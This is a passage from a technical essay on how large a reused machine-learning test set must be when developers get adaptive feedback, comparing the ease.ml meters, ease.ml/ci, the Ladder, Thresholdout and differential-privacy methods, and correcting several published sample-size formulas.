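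Dwork and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose an analyst chooses her next step using a result computed from a dataset, and that result can take at most K values. If the step she would take for each value, fixed in advance, fails with probability at most β, then the step she actually takes fails with probability at most Kβ. The theorem holds for any distribution of the data and any definition of failure, so a team could use it with a measure other than average loss if the team has a bound for a single finished model. The number of possible signals can also vary between steps. If two submissions have five possible signals each and a third has two, there are 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 histories.

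Under this argument, each extra bit of feedback doubles the number of possible models, which adds ln 2/(2ε²) examples to the required size. That is about 3,470 examples at a tolerance ε of one percentage point and 139 at five points. The increase is the same whatever the bit means. Dwork and colleagues describe a method called SparseValidate, in which the analyst may ask any yes-or-no question about the test set. A developer could ask whether her model is right on at least 90% of the cases from one hospital, and the answer would add as many examples to the required size as a pass or fail on overall accuracy.

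### The regular meter

The regular meter in ease.ml/meter reports the range that contains the gap between the latest model's validation and test scores. With m ranges, there are m possible versions of H_1, m² of H_2, and so on up to m^T of H_T. The total is

N = m + m² + … + m^T = m(m^T − 1)/(m − 1)

and the required size is

n > ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²) ≈ [T·ln m + ln(2m/((m − 1)δ))]/(2ε²)

For five signals, ten submissions and ε = δ = 0.01, the tree contains 12,207,030 models, and the test set needs about 108,000 examples. That is only about four times the 26,492 needed for a single model, because the required size grows with the logarithm of the number of models. The formula uses only the number of branches, so nobody has to write out the tree or know how the developer would respond to a signal.

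Each further submission multiplies the number of possible models by about m, which adds ln m/(2ε²) examples to the required test set. The required size therefore grows linearly with T. With five possible feedback signals and a tolerance of one percentage point, each submission adds about 8,050 examples.

More detailed feedback requires a larger test set, but the required size grows more slowly than the number of possible signals. For ten submissions, going from five possible signals to fifty raises the size from about 108,000 to 222,000.

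During the session, the developer cannot determine her model's population accuracy to within the one-point tolerance. Suppose the model gets 88% on the validation set, and the signal she receives indicates a gap of zero to five points. The test accuracy is then within five points of 88%, and the population accuracy is within one point of the test accuracy, so she knows only that the population accuracy is between 82% and 94%. After the session, the labellers release the test set and the team can compute each version's exact test score. The guarantee covers all of those scores, so each is within a point of that version's population accuracy.

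#### Checking the count

The formula of Hubis and colleagues counts m versions of H_1, which assumes that the developer receives a signal about H_0 before she builds it. If H_1 is the first model she scores, she has no signal yet, so there is only one possible H_1. There are then m versions of H_2 and m^(T−1) of H_T, and the total is

N = 1 + m + … + m^(T−1) = (m^T − 1)/(m − 1)

This is smaller by a factor of m. For ten submissions it gives 2,441,406 possible models and about 100,000 examples, compared with 108,000.

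The case T = 1 confirms the correction. One model scored without earlier feedback needs 26,492 examples, and the smaller count gives this number. The published formula gives about 34,500 because it includes a signal that the developer never received. The signal after the last submission also does not need to be counted, since it arrives too late to influence any model in the session.

If the team scores its baseline and sees the result, the published count is correct for H_1 to H_T. Including the baseline's score adds one model to the twelve million, which makes no practical difference. The published formula therefore gives a large enough test set in both cases, but about 8,000 examples more than necessary when the team doesn't score the baseline.

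### The incremental meter

Hubis and colleagues observed that developers often care only about the worst overfitting so far, because the acceptable amount usually depends on the application, not the individual model. Their incremental meter therefore reports the highest signal any submission has reached so far. If the first three submissions have gaps in ranges 1, 3 and 2, the meter shows 1, 3 and 3.

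The signal can only stay the same or rise, which rules out many histories. In the tree for m = 2 and T = 2, the history (2, 1) cannot occur, so five possible models remain instead of six.

To count the histories in general, let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a, and let h(k, t) be the number of histories of length t that end with signal k.

1. After one submission, there is one history for each signal, so h(k, 1) = 1.
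2. The meter can show k at step t + 1 only if it showed k or less at step t. Therefore h(k, t + 1) = h(1, t) + h(2, t) + … + h(k, t).
3. Applying this rule repeatedly gives h(k, 2) = k, then h(k, 3) = k(k + 1)/2, and in general h(k, t) = C(k + t − 2, t − 1).
4. Adding these numbers for all signals from 1 to m and all lengths from 1 to T gives N = C(m + T, m) − 1.

A shorter argument gives the same result. Because the signal never falls, the number of steps at each signal determines the history. For example, three steps at signal 1 and two at signal 4 can only give the history (1, 1, 1, 4, 4). Each history of at most T steps therefore corresponds to one way of dividing T steps among m signals and an extra group for steps not taken. There are C(m + T, m) ways to do this. The formula subtracts 1 to exclude the empty history at the root, which has all T steps in the extra group.

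For five signals and ten submissions, N falls from 12,207,030 to 3,002, and the required size falls from about 108,000 to 66,500. If the team doesn't score its baseline, the count is C(m + T − 1, m), or 2,002 models, and the required size is about 64,500.

The saving grows with the number of submissions. When T is much larger than m, the number of possible models is roughly T^m/m!, so its logarithm grows like m·ln T. Going from 100 submissions to 200 adds about 17,000 examples to the required test set under the incremental meter and 805,000 under the regular one.

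The developer gets less information in exchange. If the meter doesn't move, she learns only that the new version's gap is no worse than the worst range so far. She can't tell whether her last change reduced the gap. Once the meter reaches its highest signal, it can't move again, so one badly overfitted version ends all useful feedback for the rest of the session. For the emotion detector with eight versions, the incremental meter would have needed about 50,000 labels instead of 80,000. At two seconds per label, that saves one person about two working days.

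### How the sizes compare

The table compares four methods for five signals and ε = δ = 0.01. It uses the published counts for the two meters.

| Method | Possible models, T = 10 | Examples, T = 10 | Possible models, T = 100 | Examples, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models finished in advance | 10 | 38,000 | 100 | 49,500 |
| Incremental meter | 3,002 | 66,500 | 97 million | 118,000 |
| Regular meter | 12 million | 108,000 | about 10^70 | 832,000 |
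| New test set for each submission | one per set | 380,000 | one per set | 4,950,000 |

At ten submissions, the regular meter needs less than a third as many labels as drawing new test sets. At a hundred, it needs about a sixth as many, but labelling them would still take one person almost 58 days. Labelling for the incremental meter would take about eight days.

The regular meter's advantage over new test sets grows slowly with T, because the total number of examples increases at least in proportion to T for both methods. Each submission requires about ln m/(2ε²) examples with the meter and ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²) with a new test set. The advantage shrinks as the number of signals grows, and at ten submissions it disappears when the meter has about 1,200 signals.

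Exact scores are well beyond that point. On n right-or-wrong examples, accuracy can take n + 1 values, so each exact score can lead to n + 1 different next models. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows that the tree for T submissions can then contain up to (n + 1)^T models. The required size depends on n itself, because a larger test set gives more detailed scores. For ten submissions without a scored baseline and ε = δ = 0.01, the smallest n that satisfies the formula is about 627,000, while ten new test sets would take only 380,000 examples in total. Counting histories is therefore worthwhile for coarse feedback but not for exact scores. For long sessions with detailed feedback, adding random noise to the answers can reduce the growth in the required size to the square root of T, the scale that *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* gives for general adaptive estimation.

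### Pass or fail feedback

In ease.ml/ci, the sister system, the developer learns only whether each new model passes a condition that the team wrote in advance. One such condition requires accuracy above 80%, with a tolerance of five points. A test accuracy above 85% passes and one below 75% fails. Between those values the result is uncertain, and the team decides beforehand whether such cases should pass or fail, depending on which mistake would be worse.

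Renggli and colleagues reasoned that T pass or fail results can form 2^T histories. They used the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

n ≥ [T·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]/(2ε²)

For 32 submissions and δ = 0.0001, this requires 6,279 examples at a tolerance of five points and about 157,000 at one point. Guarding against errors in both directions would add 139 examples at five points and about 3,470 at one point.

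This count does not include a signal about the baseline. With T submissions, there is one possible first model, two possible second models, and so on, for a total of 2^T − 1, so 2^T is enough to cover them. The ease.ml/meter formula with m = 2 would give almost twice as many possible models for the same T because it includes the baseline signal.

At a one-point tolerance and the same confidence, a single model needs about 46,000 examples and 32 models finished in advance need about 63,000. Showing the developer one bit after each of 32 submissions raises the required size to two and a half times the 63,000 needed without feedback.

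Whether that is practical depends mostly on the tolerance. Renggli and colleagues consider a budget of up to 60,000 labels reasonable. A condition on the new model's accuracy needs about 25,000 labels at a tolerance of 2.5 points, but more than 60,000 at one point. A condition that compares the new model with the old one needs about 26,000 labels at five points and 642,000 at one.

A sharper proof couldn't reduce these numbers by much without further assumptions. Pass or fail feedback can be enough to carry out the attack that takes a majority vote of random guesses. Keeping that attack's average gap within one point takes about 1,010 examples per submission, while counting histories gives 3,470. So for long sessions, the counting formula is at most about three and a half times larger than necessary when developers can use pass or fail feedback in any way they like.

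In *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021), the designers of ease.ml/ci name this worst-case analysis as their approach's main limitation and suggest that a better model of developer behavior could reduce the number of test examples needed. Restricting what developers do, or which results the system reveals, can remove many histories from the count.

### What the argument assumes

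#### A predictable developer

The tree exists only if each feedback history leads to one particular model. Blum and Hardt assumed a deterministic developer for simplicity, as did Hubis and colleagues. No real developer is deterministic, because she might respond differently to the same signal on another day, and neural network training usually starts from random numbers.

The argument still holds when development involves randomness, as long as the randomness is independent of the test set. We can imagine listing in advance every chance event that will affect development, such as the random numbers used in training and the ideas the developer happens to have. Once the list is fixed, she is deterministic, so she has one tree and the probability of a failure is at most δ. This bound holds for every possible list, so it also holds on average over all lists. Dwork and colleagues handle randomised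 algorithms in the same way, by fixing their random bits.

The same reasoning covers the training data, the validation data and anything the developer reads during the session. If a new method appears in a journal halfway through, she can use it, because the article would have been the same with a different test set. But a colleague's results on the same test set carry information about the test examples, so they count as feedback and add branches to the tree.

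#### No other source of information about the test set

Sun and colleagues rely on the same condition for AI agents that improve themselves, whose only feedback is which versions the system keeps.

How much breaking this condition weakens the guarantee depends on how much extra information the developers receive. Suppose a team has 108,000 test examples for ten submissions, each returning one of five signals, and someone accidentally tells the developers the baseline's exact test score. That score is one of about 108,000 possible values instead of one of five, so the number of possible models rises by a factor of about 21,600. With the same test set and 99% confidence, the guarantee still holds, but its tolerance increases from 1.00 to 1.21 points.

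If the developers see all n labels of a yes-or-no task, there are at least 2^n possible histories. The formula then gives a useless tolerance of at least 59 points, however large the test set is.

If the system sometimes returns an error message instead of a signal, and whether it does so depends on the test examples, the message is effectively a sixth signal. This requires about 900 more test examples per submission at a tolerance of one point. Delays can leak information in the same way if some test examples make the evaluation slower.

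The developer may, however, change the question between submissions. The ranges on the meter could move in response to earlier answers, and the number of branches would stay the same as long as she still receives one of m answers each time.

#### A limit on submissions set in advance

T determines the depth of the tree. Stopping early is safe, even when the decision to stop depends on the signals, because the union bound already covers every shorter path.

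Each submission past T adds possible models that the calculation didn't count. With five signals, each extra submission multiplies both the number of possible models and the bound on the failure probability by about five. A test set that supports ten submissions with a 1% chance of failure has a bound of 5% after eleven and 25% after twelve. After thirteen, the bound is above 100%, so the one-point guarantee no longer holds. ease.ml/ci therefore counts how often the team has used the test set and raises an alarm when the count reaches the agreed number.

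## Which extra assumptions reduce the number of labels?

The test set sizes so far allow the developer to use every signal however she likes. Hubis et al. and Renggli et al. tried to reduce them by assuming more about how development works. Some of their reductions are sound, but two depend on developers forgetting what they learned from the test set. The examples for ease.ml/meter use ten submissions, five signals, a one-point tolerance and 99% confidence.

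### Looser tolerances when the gap is already large

A developer whose validation and test accuracies differ by 20 points may not care whether the test accuracy is off by one point or by three. Hubis and colleagues therefore give each signal k its own tolerance ε_k, from one point for the lowest signal to five points for the highest. Let N_k be the number of possible histories whose latest signal is k. The test set must then satisfy

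2N₁·exp(−2nε₁²) + 2N₂·exp(−2nε₂²) + … + 2N_m·exp(−2nε_m²) ≤ δ

The terms with larger tolerances shrink much faster as n grows, so the first term decides the size, and n is close to ln(2N₁/δ)/(2ε₁²).

The incremental meter shows the highest signal so far, so it can show signal 1 only if it has never shown anything else. With ten submissions, there is one such history of each length, so N₁ = 10, while there are 3,002 histories in total. The required test set size falls from 66,500 to 38,000, the same as for ten models finished in advance. For a hundred submissions, it falls from 118,000 to 49,500.

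This argument holds because the developer keeps receiving the same answer as long as the meter stays at signal 1, so she could have listed all her models up to that point before the session. The guarantee is weaker, though, because once the meter reaches signal 3, every later score is guaranteed only to within three points, even if the later versions have small gaps.

A team can get almost the whole saving with much tighter tolerances than these. If the tolerance loosens by just half a point after the meter moves, to 1.5 points for signals 2 to 5, the formula still gives only about 38,100 examples.

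The regular meter gains nothing because it can show the lowest signal after any version. All 2,441,406 models that the developer could build therefore need the one-point tolerance, which takes about 100,000 examples. The reduction from 108,000, which Hubis and colleagues present as an improvement, comes entirely from leaving out the signal about the baseline. Leaving it out saves just as much when every score has a one-point tolerance.

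### Several developers

Suppose two developers make five submissions each and neither learns the other's signals. Each then has her own tree of 781 possible models. The two trees contain 1,562 models, compared with 2.4 million in one tree for ten submissions, and the required size falls from 100,000 to about 63,000. (Hubis and colleagues report 71,000, which matches a count that includes a signal about each developer's starting model.)

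This count is right if the two developers work in parallel from a baseline that is independent of the test set. Hubis and colleagues instead considered a second developer who continues from the first one's latest version. They argue that she can forget the history behind that version because it is irrelevant to her own work.

However, that history determined which model the second developer received. The first developer's fifth version is one of 625 possible models, depending on her first four signals. Even if the second developer never sees those signals, she would build different models from different starting points, so each of the 625 starting points needs its own tree of 781 models. Adding the first developer's tree gives 488,906 possible models and a required test set size of about 92,000. The handoff reduces the count only because the second developer never receives the signal after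 the fifth submission.

The shorter count can fail badly when the chain is longer. Suppose 100 developers each make one change, learn whether it raised the test score, and pass on the better-scoring version. Because each developer submits only once, the formula treats their models almost as if they had all been finished in advance. But the process is the same as one developer keeping every change that raises the score. In the earlier example with 10,000 test cases and 100 useless changes, that process produced a false gain of about four points, while the formula allows about two.

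A team can still keep the number of labels needed for a handover low by limiting the information passed on. If the second developer must start from one of four models chosen before the session, the two developers can build at most 781 + 4 × 781 = 3,905 models, which requires a test set of about 68,000 examples.

### Undone steps and forgetful developers

Developers often revert to the previous version when a signal shows overfitting. Hubis and colleagues reasoned that this removes the abandoned branch from the tree. With three reversions in ten submissions, their formula reduces the required test set size for the regular meter from 100,000 to 76,000. If the developer reverts every step, it falls to 38,000.

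A developer who returns to H₃ after a bad signal about H₄ still remembers that H₄ failed and will probably try something different. Each possible signal about H₄ can lead to a different next model, so the tree keeps all its branches and the required test set size stays at 100,000.

The majority vote of random guesses fits this pattern exactly, because the attacker abandons every random classifier, then uses what she learned to build the last model. For 1,000 reversions, two signals and 10,000 test examples, the reversion formula gives a tolerance of 2.4 points at 95% confidence, but the vote's average gap is about ten points.

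The formula would be correct if the developer fixed in advance which steps she would reverse and ignored the signals about them, but then she would have no reason to ask for those signals.

*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* defines forgetting precisely. It represents everything the analyst knows as a state that changes with each answer. She is "λ-progressive" if, whenever two states receive the same answer, the distance between them shrinks to at most λ times what it was. If λ is a constant below 1, old information fades quickly enough for the error to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions. The required test set size also contains a factor of about ln(1/(1−λ))/ln(1/λ), which is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99.

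In a simpler version, a team would assume that each new model depends only on the last two signals. There would then be one possible first model, five possible second models and 25 possible versions of each later one. That makes 206 possible models over ten submissions, which would require about 53,000 labels. But the current model also counts as memory, because earlier signals shaped it. A developer who edits it therefore doesn't meet this condition, even if she has forgotten every signal. A developer who reverses a step is reacting to the latest signal, which a progressive analyst remembers best.

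*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* assumes a limit on the bias itself. Its method compares each new version of an AI agent with the current one on tasks drawn from a fixed pool. When a draw may repeat a task from an earlier round, the method requires stronger evidence, in proportion to the probability of a repeat and a chosen correction β. The guarantee assumes that reuse inflates the average result on repeated tasks by no more than β allows, which is two percentage points of apparent gain when β = 0.01. The pool can't be used to test this assumption, so a team that sets β too low loses the guarantee without knowing it.

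Revealing very little about failed attempts is also a sound way to reduce the number of labels they require. Suppose the developer learns only whether the system accepted each version, and the labellers replace the test set after the third acceptance. Most results are then identical rejections, and only the positions of the first two acceptances can affect a later model. For 100 submissions there are 166,750 possible models, so the test set needs about 87,000 examples. Without a limit on acceptances, it would need 373,000. *TAME* (2026), which studies when self-improving systems should accept a change, proves a bound of this kind with a simpler count, which gives about 119,000 examples for one score and one new version per round.

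ease.ml/ci has a mode that allows only one acceptance. The developer sees every result, but the system asks for a new test set as soon as a model passes. Until then she has seen nothing but failures, so Renggli and colleagues can use the size for models finished in advance. The saving comes at the cost of a session that may end early, which makes the mode most useful when passing is rare, for example when a new model must gain ten points.

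### Models that mostly agree

A new version of a working system usually gives the same answers as the old one in most cases. Only the cases where the answers differ can change the accuracy, and ease.ml/ci uses this to measure improvements with fewer examples.

For one test case, let D be 1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of D is the gain in accuracy. If the models disagree on at most a share p of the population, D is nonzero at most that often, so the average of D² is at most p. Bennett's inequality uses this limit:

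P(|measured gain − true gain| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−n·p·h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u) − u

When ε is much smaller than p, the exponent is close to −nε²/(2p). Hoeffding's inequality gives −nε²/2 for the same difference, because D ranges from −1 to 1. The required test set is therefore roughly p times the size given by Hoeffding's inequality.

Renggli and colleagues reserve half of δ for checking that the models really do disagree on no more than p of the cases. For T pass or fail results, the size is

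n = [T·ln 2 + ln(4/δ)] / (p·h(ε/p))

If the developers receive no results, ln T replaces T·ln 2. The table gives the sizes for 32 submissions, a one-point tolerance on the gain and 99.99% confidence.

| Largest share of disagreements (p) | Examples without feedback | Examples with pass or fail feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,000 | 34,900 |
| 10% | 29,000 | 67,700 |
| 25% | 71,200 | 166,000 |
| No limit | 267,000 | 642,000 |

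The number of histories is the same as before, since each possible pair of old and new models has a fixed disagreement rate in the population. Only the bound for each comparison changes, so the saving in labels holds even if the developer tries to overfit.

The assumption is also easy to check, because comparing two models' answers doesn't require labels, but the measured disagreement has a margin of error. If the system rejects models with a measured disagreement above 11%, and the measurement is accurate to within one percentage point, an accepted model's true rate could be as high as 12%. With p = 0.12, the test set size needed for pass or fail feedback rises from 67,700 to about 81,000. Measuring disagreement that precisely for 32 adaptive submissions also takes about 160,000 unlabelled cases.

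Even quite different models can agree on most cases. Renggli and colleagues compared five image classifiers developed from 2012 onwards, including AlexNet and ResNet. On the ImageNet test set, the models differed in whether their first answer was correct on at most 25% of the images. Renggli and colleagues expected consecutive versions of one system to differ less.

The guarantee covers only gains, not each model's accuracy. If a team accepts ten versions and measures each gain to within a point, the sum of the gains is guaranteed only to within ten points. The team could compare the tenth version directly with the baseline, but those two models probably disagree more often than consecutive versions do, so the comparison would need more examples.

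Sun and colleagues' test doesn't require choosing p in advance. It counts how often the new system wins among the cases where the two systems' outcomes differ, and calculates how likely that many wins would be if each case were a coin flip. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is about √(2dL/n), where d is the true share of such cases and L depends on the failure probability allotted to the comparison. For a given gain, the number of examples needed is therefore again proportional to d. But a team that doesn't know d in advance can't tell how small a gain its test set will detect.

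Ease.ml offers the sample-size calculator from ease.ml/ci as an open-source library. The user enters the test condition, the number of submissions and the confidence, and it calculates the required test set size.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Cases on which the submitted model and the old model give the same answer don't affect the difference in accuracy, whatever the correct answer is. The labellers can therefore wait for each submission and label only the cases on which the two models disagree.

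With p = 0.1, a one-point tolerance and 99.99% confidence, Renggli and colleagues calculate 2,188 labels per submission, or about three hours' work at five seconds per label. But their formula has no term for the number of submissions, so the confidence applies to only one comparison. Covering 32 submissions with pass or fail feedback takes a pool of 67,700 cases, and a single comparison can require about 6,800 labels, or more than nine hours' work. Later comparisons usually need fewer new labels because the labellers keep all earlier ones, and the total across all 32 submissions can never exceed 67,700.

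If unlabelled cases cost almost nothing, drawing a new test set for each submission becomes a serious alternative. Each of the 32 submissions would need 29,000 new cases, of which about 2,900 would need labels. The total would be about 93,000 labels, not much more than the maximum for the reused pool, and the developers could see any of the results. But the team would have to collect about 930,000 unlabelled cases.

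*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) studies how to certify that an update has not made a model worse. It proves that running the old and updated models on unlabelled cases makes the number of labels needed proportional to the disagreement rate, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The tenfold saving at p = 0.1 is therefore about as large as it can be.

When a language model writes free-form answers, one label per case may not be enough, because someone has to judge each version's answer separately. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out that the judgements of the previous version's answers can be reused, so each prompt takes less labelling in later rounds.

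#### Measures other than accuracy

The shortcut can fail when the team cares about a metric other than accuracy. A common example is the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and missed positives.

Labeling only the cases where two models disagree is not always enough to determine which has the higher F1 score. Suppose model A classifies 22 cases as positive that model B classifies as negative, and 10 of them are truly positive. Both models classify another 100 cases as positive and correctly classify the rest as negative. B has the higher F1 score (0.952 against 0.948) if all 100 shared positives are correct, but A does (0.39 against 0.31) if only 20 are. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify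 F1 Rankings* (2026) examines this problem with 3,200 pairs of classifiers.

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) found a similar limit for models that can decline to answer. In 108 test conditions, the candidate models disagreed on an average of 21% of the cases. Labels for those cases were enough to identify the most accurate model in every condition, but not the best model under AUGRC, a measure that also accounts for how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes. Certifying the best model under AUGRC required labeling another 41% to 42% of all the cases, drawn from those on which the models agreed.

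### Two real development histories

Hubis and colleagues applied their meters to the emotion detector and to a 2018 system that identified relations between concepts in scientific papers. Both were entries in SemEval, a series of language-processing research competitions, and went through eight versions each. The incremental meter with unequal tolerances would have needed about 25,000 labels at 90% confidence and 37,000 at 99%, compared with 200,000 to 300,000 for new test sets.

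These figures depend only on the number of submissions and the chosen settings, so any project with eight versions and the same settings would get the same figures. The researchers worked out afterwards which signals the developers would have received. Because the developers could not react to those signals, the two histories do not test whether the guarantee holds when developers react to real feedback.

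Renggli and colleagues went further and ran ease.ml/ci on the emotion detector's versions with the contest's 5,509 test examples. The condition required each new version to be at least two points more accurate than the old one, with a tolerance of two points and 99.8% confidence. They ran it in three ways:

- Without feedback, rejecting uncertain cases. A version passed only if its measured gain was above four points.
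- Without feedback, accepting uncertain cases. Any measured gain above zero was enough.
- With a pass or fail result after every version, again accepting uncertain cases.

Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 examples without feedback and about 58,000 with it. The researchers instead used Bennett's inequality and the fact that no two versions differed on more than 10% of their predictions, which reduced the number needed without feedback to below 5,509. With feedback, they would have needed more than 6,000 examples at the same tolerance, so they relaxed the tolerance to 2.2 points.

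All three tests ended with the seventh version in use, although the developer would have wanted the system to accept the eighth. The test accuracies supported the system's choice.

The result shows that a few thousand examples can be enough to compare similar models, but the margin was small. With p = 0.1, the formula without feedback requires about 5,080 examples. If the true disagreement rate could have been 12%, it requires about 6,040, which is more than the contest provided.

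## How slowly can the required size grow with the number of submissions?

If each submission can return any of several signals, counting the possible feedback histories gives a test set size that grows in proportion to T, the number of submissions. The size can grow with log T instead if the system reports only the best score so far, or if few submissions overfit. If the system reports a score for every submission, the size can grow with √T when the scores contain random noise, but it must grow at least linearly when they are exact. When T rises a hundredfold, linear growth multiplies the size by 100 and square-root growth multiplies it by 10, while logarithmic growth adds a fixed number of examples.

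### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where the leaderboard only has to show the best result. It works as follows:

1. Before the session, the organiser chooses a step size η.
2. If a submission's test loss is more than η below the best loss reported so far, the system rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and reports it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, the system repeats the old best.

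The reported loss never rises, and each change lowers it by at least η. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, it can take at most 1/η + 1 different values, however many submissions the developer makes. The submissions at which the report changed, together with the new values, determine the whole feedback history. Blum and Hardt use this to show that the developer could build at most (4T/η)^(1/η + 2) different models. With Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the reported loss stays within ε of the lowest population loss among the submissions so far if

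n ≥ [(1/η + 2)·ln(4T/η) + 1 + ln(1/δ)] / (2(ε − η)²)

The rounding and the withheld improvements use up η of the tolerance ε, which leaves ε − η for sampling error. For long sessions, the best choice of η is about ε/3, which makes the required size n roughly 27·ln(12T/ε)/(8ε³). The number of submissions, T, appears only inside the logarithm, but halving the tolerance multiplies the size by about eight instead of four.

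An exact count of the possible models gives a much smaller size than Blum and Hardt's formula. Because the reported loss can only stay the same or fall, the Ladder has the same tree of possible models as an incremental meter with one signal for each multiple of η. At a tolerance of one percentage point and 99% confidence, there are 301 such signals, and 1,000 submissions require about 7.9 million examples, compared with 48 million under the formula. At a tolerance of five points, the exact count gives 106,000 examples for 1,000 submissions and 295,000 for a million.

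A team can shrink the required test set further by starting the Ladder at a known baseline. If the baseline errs on 20% of cases and the system reports only improvements on that, the number of possible signals falls from 301 to 61. For 1,000 submissions and a tolerance of one percentage point, the required size falls from 7.9 million cases to 2.7 million.

During the session, the Ladder guarantees only the best score, so a developer whose submission fails to beat the record can't tell whether it missed narrowly or by a lot. As with the meters, the guarantee also covers the hidden test scores, here to within ε − η, so the labellers can release them after the session.

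Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can track the best score with fewer than about ln T/ε² examples, even if all the models are finished in advance. This left a gap between the lower bound, which grows as 1/ε², and the upper bound, which grows as 1/ε³. For a single score, the noisy variant in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* reduces the upper bound to 1/ε^2.5, apart from logarithmic factors.

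Because an organiser may not know which step size to choose, Blum and Hardt offer a version of the Ladder that reports a new score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models' losses. They describe this test as a heuristic, because adaptive submissions violate its assumptions. They tried it on 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle photo-quality competition with 3,600 public test labels, and the rankings barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the trial shows that the Ladder preserves a good ranking but doesn't show whether it can correct one distorted by overfitting.

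A leaderboard with one Ladder per team also relies on each team having only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the required test set size grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If organisers can't limit teams to one account, Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, compares each submission's test score with a score the developer already has. It answers every submission but reveals new information only about those that overfit. The original version used the training score for comparison, but the guarantee holds for any estimate, so a team can use the validation score instead.

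The organiser sets a threshold θ, a noise level σ and a budget B. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes large values exponentially rare.

1. The system adds noise of scale 2σ to the threshold.
2. For each submission, it computes the gap between the validation and test scores and compares it with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise of scale 4σ to the comparison.
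3. If the gap is below the threshold, the system returns the validation score.
4. If the gap is above it, the system returns the test score with noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the system stops answering.

A submission that doesn't overfit uses none of the budget because the developer gets back a number she already knew. She learns only that the gap was small. Even many such answers reveal little about which examples are in the test set, and the noise hides how close any gap was to the threshold. A corrected score contains new information about the test set, so the system has to limit how many it gives.

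For a tolerance of ε, the proof sets θ = 3ε/4 and σ = ε/(96·ln(4T/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer is then within ε of the population score until B submissions have had validation scores that were wrong by more than ε/2. The required size grows with ln T for a fixed budget B, and roughly with √B when the budget is large.

The constants are very large, though. For any realistic budget, the theorem requires about 1,536·B·ln(4T/δ)/ε² examples. With 1,000 submissions, a budget of ten, a one-point tolerance and 99% confidence, that comes to about two billion examples. Drawing a new test set for every submission would take 61 million. At these settings, Thresholdout needs fewer examples than drawing new test sets does only if fewer than about one in 3,200 submissions overfit.

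Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones and did not intend them for direct use. Their simulation used 10,000 test examples, a threshold of four points, and less noise than the proof requires. The analyst who had reached a false accuracy of 63% on random labels now got an estimate accurate to within four points. When 20 of the 10,000 attributes did predict the label, she still found a good classifier.

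Counting histories gives a similar guarantee with far fewer examples and no noise. SparseValidate, which gives yes-or-no answers, also has a budget that limits how many answers can signal a problem. Dwork and colleagues note that it can return a rounded correction as well. Suppose the system returns the validation score if it is within 0.75 points of the test score, and otherwise returns the test score rounded to the nearest point. With ten corrections in 1,000 submissions, the developer could build about C(1000, 10)·101⁹ models. Keeping all their test scores within 0.25 points of their population scores takes about 8.1 million examples, and every answer is then within a point of the population score. Thresholdout's required size grows more slowly with B, but this would outweigh its larger constants only at budgets no real session would reach.

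### Noisy scores for every submission

If many submissions may overfit and the developer wants a score for each one, the system can add random noise to every score. The analysis of this method uses differential privacy, a condition developed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. A procedure is (a, b)-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^a, plus b. When a and b are small, someone who sees the scores can hardly tell whether a particular example was in the test set.

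Replacing one example changes an exact score by at most 1/n, but the developer can see even a tiny change and respond by building a completely different model. Smith explains that the solution is to require the distribution of answers to be stable. With enough noise, the old and new test sets produce nearly the same range of answers with nearly the same probabilities.

Two properties make this useful over a long session. First, the developer can't weaken the guarantee by processing the answers, so it also covers every model she builds from them. Second, the privacy loss from T noisy answers grows with about √T, because the evidence in the answers partly cancels, like steps in a random walk.

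#### Why stability makes the scores accurate

The following proof comes from *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019). If we know all the answers at the end of the session but not the test set, many test sets could have produced those answers, some more likely than others. We draw one at random according to each test set's probability given the answers.

1. The noise is small, so the reported scores are close to the scores on the real test set. Given the answers, the imagined test set has the same distribution as the real one. The reported scores are therefore also close to the average score over all the test sets we might draw.
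2. The answers barely depend on any one example, so knowing them barely changes the probabilities for that example. Each example in the imagined test set therefore follows nearly the population distribution, and a model's average score over such test sets is close to its population score.
3. Both statements concern the same average, so the reported scores are close to the population scores.

If the answers are (a, b)-differentially private, the error in step 2 is about e^a − 1 (close to a) plus a small allowance for b. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) had already proved this kind of transfer less directly.

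If each score has noise with standard deviation σ, the privacy loss over T submissions is proportional to √T/(nσ), where n is the size of the test set. This loss and σ must each be at most a fraction of ε, so n must grow as √T/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Bassily and colleagues proved this rate, which improved on an earlier √T/ε^2.5.

With Gaussian noise, the required size n also contains a factor of about √(ln T), where T is the number of submissions, because the largest noise value grows slowly with the number of values drawn. Dagan and Kur (2020), in *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy*, designed noise that never exceeds a fixed limit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* uses this noise to remove the factor, so at fixed accuracy and confidence, n grows as √T, up to a constant factor.

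### How far the growth can fall

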